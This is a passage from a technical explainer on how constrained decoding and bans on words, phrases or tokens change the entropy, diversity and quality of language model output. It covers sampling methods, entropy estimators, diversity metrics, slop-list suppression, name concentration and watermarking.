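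Sequential Monte Carlo methods work on many drafts at once. At each step the program extends every draft by a token, gives less weight to drafts that took an improbable route around the rule, and then copies heavily weighted drafts over the others. With enough drafts, the result approaches exact conditioning. Dang and colleagues needed far fewer drafts because they trained a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model and used it to estimate how likely each draft was to end up satisfying the rule, so fewer drafts headed towards dead ends. Their method also guarantees a finished text within a set length, whereas a masked model can keep opening brackets until it has no room left to close them.

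*GrammarRL* (2026) does the extra work during training, using reinforcement learning, so generating each output takes no additional computation. This raised the scores of masked outputs by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks. The method was designed to improve the single output a model gives when it always picks the most likely allowed token, so these results aren't evidence about the variety of outputs.

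The bias also appears in diffusion language models, which start with a text of blanks and fill in a few at a time. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives a procedure that samples exactly from the allowed texts at each step. But *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) shows that sampling exactly at each step can still bias the final text, because the model keeps only some of the tokens it draws and predicts the rest again. A correction has to account for how the new predictions change the probability of obeying the rule.

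### Writing without a vowel

A lipogram is a text that avoids a particular letter. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to do five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, once without each of the five vowels, which made 25 prompts. Each method generated up to 200 tokens per prompt and was stopped after 2,000 model calls. Four AI researchers each rated 25 of the 100 results without knowing which method had produced them. They scored the quality of the writing and whether it avoided the letter by choosing suitable words or by some trick.

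| Method | Quality (1–5) | Intent of the rule (1–3) | Model calls per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Approximately aligned decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

All 25 unrestricted texts contained the forbidden letter, so the prompt alone never worked. Masking removed the letter but left damaged words. In one masked text, which explains how to tie a tie without using the letter "I", the tie is called a "necktube" and measured in "unches", presumably because the model had begun an ordinary word and could not finish it. Other masked texts have missing letters or Cyrillic letters that look the same as the ones they replace.

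ASAp scored badly because it had often produced only a word or two, such as "To create", when it reached the limit of 2,000 calls. Its score therefore doesn't show that exact conditioning produces poor text. The gap of about one point between masking and approximately aligned decoding is a little over twice its standard error. That is reasonable evidence of a difference in quality for a test with one rating per text, but the ratings don't measure variety.

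The choice of letter matters too. In *Gatsby without the 'E'* (2025), language models rewrote *The Great Gatsby* without certain letters. The rewrites kept almost all of the meaning when the missing letters were no more frequent than "u", which makes up 3.6% of English text. Above that frequency, similarity to the original fell exponentially, and the text eventually became gibberish.

Exact methods need little extra compute when violations are rare. Melcer and colleagues also had a 15-billion-parameter code model write Python programs under a rule against calling functions that don't exist. On the 233 tasks where the methods' outputs differed, the first attempt passed the tests 22.1% of the time with masking, 25.9% with approximately aligned decoding and 26.1% with ASAp, which needed only 1.56 model calls per token. Without the rule, it passed 21.4% of the time, so the rule raised the pass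 rate by only 0.7 points with masking but by more than 4 points with the other two methods.

Their checker deliberately let doubtful code through. Cesario (2026) found in *Language Models Need Some Space* that masks which also reject some valid programs can make a model considerably worse at doing what the user asked. Exact conditioning wouldn't fix this, because the rule itself forbids good answers.

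### Top-k and nucleus sampling are bans too

Many programs forbid most of the vocabulary at every step to avoid incoherent text. Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling allows the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen share, such as 90%. Both then rescale the probabilities of the allowed tokens at that step, which makes them forms of masking. Temperature sampling forbids nothing, but it makes likely tokens more likely by raising every probability to a power and rescaling.

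Kempton and Burrell illustrate the bias with the sentence opening "The cat sat on". If the model may use only the two most likely tokens at each of the next two steps, exact conditioning gives "a fence" a probability of 0.038, while rescaling step by step gives it 0.125, over three times as much.

The reason is visible in the formula for a complete text. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$. Step-by-step rescaling gives the text a probability of

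$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_N}$$

whereas exact conditioning divides every allowed text by the same number. The two methods agree only if the product of the $Z_t$ is the same for all allowed texts. Exact conditioning, as the account in terms of pressure showed, maximizes entropy plus average log-probability. Kempton and Burrell prove that top-k and nucleus sampling maximize a different sum:

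$$\text{entropy} + \text{average log-probability} + \text{average of } \log \frac{1}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_N}$$

Mathematicians call the distribution that maximizes such a sum an equilibrium state. The added distortion term is largest for texts that pass through steps where the rule removes a lot of probability. Favouring those texts does not make them better or more varied. Temperature sampling has a similar term.

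To measure the distortion, Kempton and Burrell generated 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts with Llama 2-7B for each setting. For each pair, they calculated how much step-by-step rescaling had changed the relative probability of the two texts. They chose the settings so that all three methods rescaled by about the same amount on average. The table gives the factor for the median pair.

| Settings (top-k; temperature; nucleus) | Top-k | Temperature | Nucleus |
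|---|---|---|---|
| 5; 0.91; 77% | 5,600 | 74 | 11 |
| 50; 0.95; 88% | 27 | 11 | 2.9 |
| 150; 0.99; 96% | 7.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

At each step, nucleus sampling allows tokens whose total probability is at least the chosen share, and often well above it. This minimum is probably why nucleus sampling does best. Top-k sampling has no such minimum, because the five most likely tokens may cover nearly all of the probability at one step and a small part of it at the next.

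Researchers already knew that top-k sampling offers a worse compromise between likely and varied text than nucleus sampling. Kempton and Burrell repeated the comparison with 15-token texts. For both methods, exact conditioning produced texts with a higher probability under the model at any given entropy, and it removed the difference between the methods. The disadvantage of top-k sampling in this test therefore came entirely from the rescaling and not from its choice of tokens.

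Kempton and Burrell remark that designers of methods that restrict a model's tokens think hard about which tokens to allow and much less about how to divide the probability among them. In *Top-H Decoding*, for example, Potraghloo (2025) chooses tokens that keep as much probability as possible under a limit on entropy, and reports gains of up to 25.63% over an established method in creative writing tests. Kempton and Burrell's result suggests that dividing the probability deserves as much attention as choosing the tokens.

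Llama 2-7B dates from 2023, and the distortion from top-k sampling is probably smaller in current assistants. Kempton and Burrell expect it to shrink as a model's next-token distribution becomes more concentrated, because there is then less probability to cut off. At a branching factor of 1.2, the fifty most likely tokens should hold almost all of the probability. The distortion from phrase bans may instead grow, because a ban can remove the token that held most of the probability.

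## How is the diversity of a model's output measured?

Researchers estimate a language model's entropy from samples. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they can estimate it in bits and compare the result with the formulas for exact conditioning and masking. Many studies compare only the sampled texts, which gives scores that are not in bits.

### Two ways to estimate entropy

The simplest estimate is the average surprise of sampled texts, as in the earlier example of 10,000 texts. It needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

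The other estimate uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have chosen. A program calculates the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step of a sampled text and adds up the results. Yang and colleagues call this sum the realized entropy. By the chain rule, the average of these sums is also the model's entropy.

With Shannon's four-letter source, the second method is much less noisy. Every letter has an entropy of 1.75 bits, so any text of 100 letters has a realized entropy of exactly 175 bits, and one sample is enough. The surprise of such a text depends on which letters came up and typically differs from 175 bits by about 8. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) reports that next-token entropies also give a much less noisy estimate in language models.

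The advantage isn't guaranteed. In the toy model that writes three tokens and may not write AAA, exact conditioning makes all 26 allowed strings equally likely. Every string therefore has the same surprise, 4.70 bits, while the realized entropies range from 4.14 to 4.75 bits.

On long texts, the two methods agree. Let $H_t$ be the entropy of the next-token distribution at step $t$. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\log_2\frac{1}{P(y_1 \dots y_N)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t \;\to\; 0$$

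as $N$ grows, with a probability that approaches 1. At each step, the surprise of the chosen token differs from $H_t$ by an amount that averages zero, whatever came before. These differences are uncorrelated, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt{N}$, and dividing by $N$ makes it vanish. Yang and colleagues give a proof along these lines, adapted from earlier work, that doesn't assume the text behaves the same way throughout. In Shannon's example, the typical gap is 0.08 bits per letter after 100 letters and 0.008 after 10,000.

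This agreement applies to each text separately. If the first word determines whether a text is in English or French, even an endless English text gives no information about the entropy of the French ones, so a good estimate still requires many texts.

### The branching-factor estimator

Yang and colleagues combine the two methods. Their program uses realized entropy for short texts and surprise for long ones, where storing the full distribution at every step would take too much memory. They recommend switching at 20 to 50 tokens. The result for each text, divided by its length, is a number $e_i$ of bits per token, and the estimated branching factor for a prompt is

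$$\tilde{B} = 2^{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e_i}$$

with $M = 50$ sampled texts. They then average over prompts.

Dividing each text's surprise by its length before averaging gives short texts as much weight as long ones. Suppose half of a model's answers have 10 tokens and 20 bits of surprise, and the other half have 1,000 tokens and 500 bits. The average of the two rates is 1.25 bits per token, but the average over all the tokens the model writes is only 0.51 bits. Averaging the total surprise of each response instead gives the entropy of whole responses.

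Branching factors also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. If its tokens were twice as long, the same text would have half as many, each with twice the entropy, and the branching factor would be squared. Yang and colleagues therefore compare different model families only by the ratio of the branching factors before and after training. This ratio would be squared too, although they say it doesn't depend on the tokens. A fall from 12 to 1.2, which is a tenfold reduction, would become a hundredfold reduction from 144 to 1.44. The ratio of the two entropies, about 13.6, would stay the same.

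### Small samples and missing tokens

When Yang and colleagues increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, their entropy estimate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept rising. They conclude that small samples systematically underestimate entropy because they miss rare texts. A single small sample usually does give too low an estimate, but the average over many small samples does not. Suppose 99% of a model's texts have a surprise of 100 bits and 1% have a surprise of 1,000 bits, so the entropy is 109 bits. About 96% of four-text samples contain no rare text and give an estimate of 100 bits. Most of the others contain one rare text and give 325 bits, and the average over many samples is 109 bits.

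Entropy can be estimated from how often each text occurs in a sample, without using the model's probabilities, but this estimate is biased low. Averaging the estimates from repeated samples of the same size does not remove the bias. With fifty responses, the estimate can be at most $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits, even if the true entropy of the model's responses is 300 bits.

Truncation causes a larger error. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 at some step and 1,024 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is 1.47 bits. Nucleus sampling at 90%, the setting in Yang and colleagues' main experiments, keeps only the first token, which reduces the entropy to zero. That figure is correct for the output users see at that setting, but it is not the model's entropy. If truncation always removes the forbidden word anyway, the ban will seem to have no effect on entropy.

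Some companies' interfaces return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, calculated the entropy of GPT-4o's output from the top 20 probabilities at each step, rescaled to sum to 1. In the example above, this method would give 0.03 bits instead of 1.47. Mitchell avoided high temperatures because too many sampled tokens fell outside the top 20.

### Entropy calibration

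A model's entropy can be high because it writes many good texts or because it writes gibberish. One way to tell these cases apart is to compare the entropy, which is the average negative log probability the model assigns to its own texts, with the log loss, which is the same average over human texts. A model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies when this happens. Text tends to be incoherent when the entropy is above the log loss and repetitive when it is below.

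Cao and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and computer code, drawing 5,000 samples of up to 1,024 tokens for each combination of model and text type. In models not trained as assistants, the entropy per token rose as the text went on, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. They attribute the rise to the model sometimes drawing a rare token it hardly saw in training, which makes the text after it less predictable. Larger models did little better on articles and stories.

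Yang and colleagues usually found that the branching factor instead falls as the text gets longer. Both groups tested Llama 3, but Yang and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which removes the rare tokens that could derail a text. I think the difference in sampling explains much of the disagreement, although their prompts also differed.

A drift in either direction complicates before-and-after comparisons. If a ban shortens answers, the entropy per token will change even if the model is as varied as before at every position. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the same positions in both sets of texts, as Yang and colleagues did when they compared models that write out their reasoning with models that answer directly.

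A fall in entropy may also be an improvement, if the model was writing too much nonsense before. Cao and colleagues therefore use log loss as a measure of diversity, because the loss rises when a model assigns lower probability to some of what people write. Lowering the temperature and training models as assistants both reduced entropy but raised the loss.

Log loss on human text becomes infinite if even one text contains the forbidden phrase, because a model that obeys the ban gives that text a probability of zero. If we use only human texts that obey the ban, exact conditioning lowers the log loss by exactly the KL divergence of the conditioned model from the original. Any increase on those texts therefore comes from something other than removing the forbidden outputs.

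### Entropy from the text alone

Some estimators need no probabilities at all. Mitchell uses one that the mathematician Ioannis Kontoyiannis and colleagues published in 1998. For each position $i$ in a text of $n$ words, let $\Lambda_i$ be the length of the shortest string starting there that has not occurred earlier. The estimate in bits per word is

$$\hat{H} = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_i \Lambda_i}$$

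For "the cat sat the cat ran", the lengths are 1, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1, and the estimate is 1.72 bits per word. Six different words would give 2.58. The estimate is too high for short texts because the early words have little before them to match, so Mitchell used the first 1,500 words of each document and discarded shorter documents.

The estimate was positively correlated with the entropy calculated from the model's probabilities on 197 documents by GPT-4o. On 80 documents by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was only 0.18 and could have been due to chance. Mitchell found that Llama's entropy on these documents depended mostly on how familiar the topic was, which has little to do with repeated phrases.

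A more basic problem for bans is that the estimator measures repetition within one text, not variety among several answers. A model that always writes the same 1,500-word essay has zero entropy, but this method would give it the same score as an ordinary essay.

### Varied wording and varied meaning

Lexical diversity is variety of wording, and semantic diversity is variety of meaning. Here are two sets of answers to the question of what to give a gardener:

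| Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|
| Buy her new pruning shears. | Buy her a book. |
| Secateurs would make a lovely gift. | Buy her a rose. |
| How about a pair of garden clippers? | Buy her a hat. |
| Good pruners always please gardeners. | Buy her a spade. |

The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. For single words it is 96% in Set 1 and 44% in Set 2, although Set 1 contains only one gift idea and Set 2 contains four.

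Longer texts get lower scores because common words are bound to recur. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a corrected version that divides the number of different n-grams by

$$V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)$$

This is the expected number of different items in $T$ random draws from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely ones. The correction is small in practice. Sixteen answers of 200 tokens have 3,200 tokens in total, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 the formula gives 3,149, which is 1.6% fewer. Real text repeats common words far more often than uniform draws would, so much of the effect of length remains after the correction.

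Researchers compare meanings using an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The embedding distance of a set of answers is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. It is 0 if all the answers have the same embedding and around 1 if they are unrelated.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of dissimilar answers. For $K$ answers, a program puts the similarities in a $K \times K$ matrix, divides it by $K$, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is two to the power of their entropy:

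$$\text{Vendi} = 2^{-\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i}$$

Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as 1.38 answers. Identical answers count as one, and $K$ unrelated answers count as $K$. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the Vendi score and the embedding distance should agree because both are computed from the same similarities, so agreement between the two measures isn't independent evidence.

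Embeddings can miss contradictions. "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop opens at ten" are about the same thing but cannot both be true. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues use a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, they subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both orders of the pair. They then average over all pairs and subtract that average from 1. A score near 0 means the answers imply each other, and a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications. The score can't distinguish a real range of opinions from an inconsistent model.

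None of these measures can replace entropy. Yang and colleagues compared branching factors with distinct n-gram scores and found that the correlation was strongly positive for some models and tasks, strongly negative for others, and sometimes absent. If a model picks evenly between two synonyms, that choice adds one bit of entropy, but the model's answers hardly differ.

### Comparing measures with a bound in bits

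| Measure | Scale | Comparison with a bound in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise, realized entropy | Bits per text | Direct |
| Branching factor | Choices per token | After taking the logarithm, for texts of equal length |
| Entropy of meanings | Bits | Never exceeds the entropy of the texts |
| Vendi score | 1 to the number of samples | Its logarithm gives a lower limit on entropy |
| Text-only entropy estimate | Bits per word | None, because it describes repetition within a text |
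| Distinct n-grams, embedding distance, contradiction score | Scores without a unit | None |

To find the entropy of meanings, a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. In the gardener example, this gives 0 bits for Set 1 and 2 bits for Set 2.

The limit on the entropy of meanings applies to its level but not to how much a ban lowers it. The program described earlier tells one joke half the time and otherwise picks one of 1,024 others. If those 1,024 are all versions of a single different joke, forbidding the frequent one raises the entropy of the texts by 4 bits but lowers the entropy of the meanings from 1 bit to zero.

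The logarithm of the Vendi score gives a lower limit on the output's entropy that holds on average over many samples. The limit is weak because, with 16 answers, it can't exceed 4 bits even if the true entropy is much higher.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test runs the model on the same prompts with and without the ban and measures the variety of its answers to each prompt separately. Pooling answers across prompts would make a model look varied even if it gave only one answer to each prompt.

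The models being compared must also use the same temperature and truncation. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the makers of the untrained base model recommend 1.0. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't measure the base model at its most varied.

Estimating entropy from sampled texts requires probabilities computed with the same sampling settings that produced the texts. Suppose a model picks between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy to 0.10 bits. A researcher who samples at 0.5 but records the original probabilities will get an estimate of about 0.19 bits, which is wrong for both distributions.

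High diversity can also be a sign of bad text. Ahmed and Singh compared methods for generating stories using Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text's wording overlaps with the others. Stories sampled at a temperature of 1.5 had by far the least overlap, but most were gibberish, and a language model judge never preferred them to the reference method's stories. Where answers can be right or wrong, Karouzos and colleagues calculate diversity both for all the answers and for only the correct ones.

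To separate the effect of a ban from other changes, a researcher also needs the probability ε of the forbidden set and the entropy inside and outside it, all measured before the ban. In the earlier example of 10,000 texts, the average surprise was 300 bits overall and 301 bits for the 9,400 allowed texts, so it was about 284.3 bits for the 600 forbidden ones. Subtracting $\log_2(1/0.06)$, or 4.1 bits, gives an entropy of 280.3 bits inside the forbidden set. The entropy outside it is 300.9 bits, which exact conditioning would leave unchanged. If the model's entropy is only 250 bits after the ban, removing the forbidden texts can't explain the drop.

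This calculation works only with surprise, because realized entropy includes tokens that the model could have chosen but didn't, and some of those would have led to forbidden texts. If an allowed token has probability 0.9 and a forbidden one has 0.1, removing the forbidden token leaves only one choice, so the remaining entropy is 0 bits. The calculation gives 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 bits with surprise, but 0.47 − 0.15 = 0.32 bits with realized entropy.

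To estimate the divergence cost, the researcher draws texts from the model after the ban and averages $\log_2(Q/P)$, where $Q$ is a text's new probability and $P$ its old one. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) recommends instead adding up the exact divergence of the next-token distributions along each text. This estimate is also right on average, and unlike the simple average, it can't be negative. It was much less noisy than the simple average in their tests on GPT-2. They state that it is never noisier, but exact conditioning is an exception, because $Q/P$ is then the same for every allowed text and the simple average has no noise.

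A popular alternative underestimates the divergence when texts are banned. Many software libraries for training language models add $P/Q - 1$ to the logarithm (in nats) for each text. This term normally averages zero, and adding it ensures that the estimate is never negative. But Amini and colleagues note that it averages zero only if the new model can write everything the old one can, and a ban breaks that condition. In the example with 6% forbidden texts, the true divergence is 0.062 nats, but the formula gives 0.002.

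## How much diversity is lost when lists of words and phrases are banned?

Developers often ban words because a model overuses them. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) call such overused patterns "slop" in *Antislop*, which compares 2,000 pieces of creative writing from Google's Gemma 3 12B with human writing. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often in the model's texts, and the phrase "heart hammered ribs" (small words are left out) appeared 1,192 times as often.

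From these comparisons they made lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns, which they enforced with four methods. The shortest list has 1,000 single words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases. Because all four methods use the same lists, the results show how much depends on the method.

### Four ways to enforce the same list

Token banning uses the −100 setting, which can only block single tokens. If a pattern takes several tokens, the setting blocks the first one. For example, a model may split "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic". Blocking "cat" to ban "catatonic" also removes all other words that begin with that token. Similarly, a ban on "took a deep breath" would remove "took" from every sentence.

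Blocking "cat" reduces capacity negligibly, but it may reduce the model's entropy much more, depending on how often the model uses words that begin with "cat".

With the Antislop sampler, the model generates text until a complete forbidden pattern appears. The sampler then goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. Because it waits for the complete pattern, a token such as "cat" stays available for other words. A mask would act only on the last token of a phrase, whereas the sampler can replace the phrase from its first token, though it never revises the text before it.

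The other two methods fine-tune the model on the sampler's corrections. Each training example contains text that stops where a forbidden pattern would begin, the token the sampler rejected there, and some acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Here it raises the probability of one alternative relative to the rejected token, and the gap between their scores keeps widening as training continues. Paech and colleagues' method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), raises several alternatives at once. It stops raising them when their scores exceed the rejected token's by a set margin, and it penalizes changes to the scores of all other tokens.

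### Soft bans

The sampler has a strength setting $s$ between 0 and 1, which determines how far it lowers the first token's probability:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

At $s = 0.2$ the probability falls by a factor of 100, and at $s = 1$ it falls by a factor of ten billion, which is a complete ban in practice. The program then discards every token that is much less likely than the top one and samples from the rest.

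Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099. "Mural" is then a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry", which is below the program's threshold of one tenth, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left and the program lets it through. With $s = 0.4$, "Tapestry" would drop to 0.000099, and "Mural" would be five times as likely as "Tapestry".

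To test whether the methods still permit a forbidden phrase when a user needs it, Paech and colleagues asked for 500-word stories that contain the phrase exactly three times. At $s = 0.4$, the sampler fully allowed the forbidden phrases in these stories but removed about 90% of them from ordinary stories. By the earlier formula for rare phrases in random text, cutting a phrase to a tenth of its usual frequency loses about two thirds as much entropy as eliminating it. The practical benefit of a soft ban is probably larger than this estimate, because the phrases it lets through are mostly those with no good substitute.

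The sampler is slow because it rewrites so much. It cut tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, although Paech and colleagues consider these worst-case figures.

### The same list can cost a quarter of the diversity or almost none

Paech and colleagues measure lexical diversity as an average of six scores, including the distinct n-gram scores for one, two and three words and the share of different words within a moving window of 500 words. The average is scaled so that the original model scores 100. GPT-5 graded the writing quality of 1,000 texts per condition on a scale that goes up to 100.

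| Method | Patterns on the list | Reduction in forbidden patterns | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |

With a list of 8,000 patterns, DPO and FTPO suppress the patterns about equally well, but DPO reduces lexical diversity by 26% and FTPO by 5%. The loss therefore depends mostly on the method, although diversity falls under both methods as the list grows. Even if all 8,000 patterns were single tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000, the capacity loss would be only 0.12 bits per token under either method.

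Token banning did the most damage. With 8,000 patterns, it lowered writing quality to 28 and made the texts repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The sampler removed every forbidden pattern and left quality slightly above the original model's. Paech and colleagues plot lexical diversity for both methods but give no figures. Token banning's effect on lexical diversity is hard to infer from its quality score, because repetition lowers diversity, while misspellings count as new words and raise it.

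The comparison with DPO is somewhat unfair, because DPO's result depends on a parameter that limits how far training can move the model from the original. With a stricter setting and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO kept writing quality within 1% of the original but removed only 74.7% of the forbidden patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. Paech and colleagues report only quality and suppression for this setting, not diversity, which would show how much of the 26% loss was avoidable.

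FTPO can also ruin a model. Effectively switching off the margin at which training stops removed 98% of the patterns, but quality fell to 19.6 and the model ended up repeating single words. Penalizing changes more strongly than usual removed only 56% of the patterns, and quality was 69.7.

The results for other models are similar but cover only lists of 1,000 patterns. FTPO left lexical diversity at 102 in Mistral Small and at just under 100 in Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed only 66% of the patterns. A score near 100 means that the model uses about as wide a vocabulary as before, but it may still write less variedly than people do. On the diversity measure in *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, every model scored higher than its human reference.

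### Too many words and too few spellings

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) compared token bans with backtracking in the game of Taboo, where a player describes a word without using certain related words. The models played in Italian with 194 cards.

The token ban blocked every token that begins a forbidden stem or starts with one. For "gatto" (cat), this would include the fragment "ga", which also begins "galleria". The backtracking method checked each word once it was complete and went back only if the word's stem was forbidden.

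With Gemma 3 4B, 98.5% of descriptions obeyed the rules under the token ban, 96.4% under backtracking and 91.2% with only a written instruction. Most failures under the first two methods were descriptions that contained the answer, which neither method blocked. Backtracking therefore kept the harmless words available, with compliance only 2.1 percentage points lower than under the token ban.

Backtracking also made the descriptions more informative than the instruction did. The right word was among Gemma's ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of the descriptions written with backtracking and 11.3% of those written with the instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the ban pushes a model towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases.

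A token ban can also block too little, as with "Hello World". If every run of letters in "catatonic" were a token, there would be 256 ways to split the word, so blocking the usual split would leave 255 others. Programs such as the Antislop sampler avoid this problem by searching the finished text for the word.

*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) gives an example with two lines of code that a model might write, each with two possible splits:

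| Text | Probability of one split | Probability of the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| foo(123) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| bar(456) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the example, the software allows only some ways of splitting text into tokens. If it excludes the splits with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 because their tokens cross boundaries in the code, bar(456) becomes the more likely output, even though the unconstrained model gives foo(123) a higher probability.

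In the same example, if an incomplete ban forbids only the likelier split of foo(123) and the remaining probabilities are rescaled, the model still writes foo(123) a third of the time. The entropy of the token sequences falls from 1.85 to 1.46 bits, but the entropy of the texts falls only from 0.97 to 0.92 bits. Measuring in tokens would exaggerate the loss, because most of it is variation in how the same text is split, which readers never see.

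Without such a ban, models seem to rarely use unusual splits. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), Qwen3-8B chose from lists of 500 to 5,000 allowed strings, always taking the most likely token. In all 400 samples, it produced the same tokens whether the software allowed every split or only the standard one. Random sampling might produce more unusual splits, but the test suggests that they matter mainly when a ban has removed the usual one.

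### New favourites replace the old ones

Paech and colleagues' software searches for slop again after enforcing the first list, because new overused patterns can emerge. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured this effect for character names. Twenty models wrote stories in four languages, about 200 per model for each method. One method was to list the model's 20 most frequent names in the prompt and tell the model not to use them.

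The table gives averages across models. Its last column describes a method that tracks how often each name occurs.

| Measure | No ban | 20 names banned | Frequency tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different names per model | 75 | 154 | 206 |
| Share of the most frequent name | 20.9% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| Chance that two characters share a name | 7.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Share of real first names in English stories | 52% | 20% | 44% |

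The ban more than doubled the number of different names. The entropy formula predicts this kind of increase when a ban removes a few heavily overused outputs. Whole-text measures do not detect it because names make up so little of a story. The average distinct score for word pairs was 0.976 with and without the ban.

However, the remaining names became more concentrated. Collisions on names that had not been common before rose from 0.2% to 1.4% of all pairs of characters. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, in which suppressing the most common names makes others more common. For example, Gemma 3 27B replaced "Tiber" with "Hemlock".

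Simple arithmetic may explain some of the balloon effect. Under exact conditioning, a ban that removes a share $\varepsilon$ of all name choices raises collisions among the surviving names by a factor of $1/(1-\varepsilon)^2$, so removing 62% of the choices would be enough for a sevenfold rise. A ban on 20 names could plausibly remove that much, since the top five alone accounted for 45.5% of characters.

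Rescaling cannot explain everything, though. Before the ban, Llama 3.3 70B gave characters proper names in 12% of its stories. With the ban in its prompt, it began naming characters all the time, using "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times in about 200 stories. Its chance of a collision rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. A ban in the prompt is also an instruction about what to pay attention to, and this one apparently led the model to treat names as important.

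Frequency tracking limits how often each name appears instead of banning a fixed list. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names. The program skips any set containing a name that made up at least 2% of the names in the model's earlier stories or in the current run, unless all five sets contain such a name. Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets, which reduced collisions by 89% even without the limit. The procedure uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story directly.

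Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. Its chance of a collision was 4.4%, compared with 9.1% for the ordinary version, but "Tiber" was still its most common name. Training against a list reduced name collisions, though much less than the frequency limit did.

### Forbidding half of the vocabulary

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that forbids half of all tokens at every step so that a program can later recognize the text as a model's output. Before each token, a random number generator seeded with the previous token divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list of equal size, and the model may use only green tokens. Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the lists and count the red tokens, which make up about half of a human text and none of a watermarked one.

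With $q$ tokens in the vocabulary, $q/2$ remain available at each step, so the capacity loss is exactly

$$\log_2 q - \log_2 \frac{q}{2} = 1 \text{ bit per token}$$

A model that chose evenly among many tokens would also lose about 1 bit of entropy per token, but an assistant with a branching factor of 1.2 has only 0.26 bits per token to lose. The divergence doesn't shrink with the branching factor. A text of $T$ tokens written without knowledge of the lists has only about a one in $2^T$ chance of avoiding every red token, so even exact conditioning typically produces a divergence of about 1 bit per token or more.

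Like any mask, the rule does the most harm where the next token is almost certain. After "Barack", nearly every text continues with "Obama", which is on the red list half of the time. If "Obama" has a probability of 0.99, masking it makes the model's distribution diverge from the original by at least 6.6 bits at that step. Entropy may rise there, because the model must choose among many unlikely tokens. Wouters (2023), in *Optimizing Watermarks for Large Language Models*, calls the hard rule's effect on text quality unacceptable.

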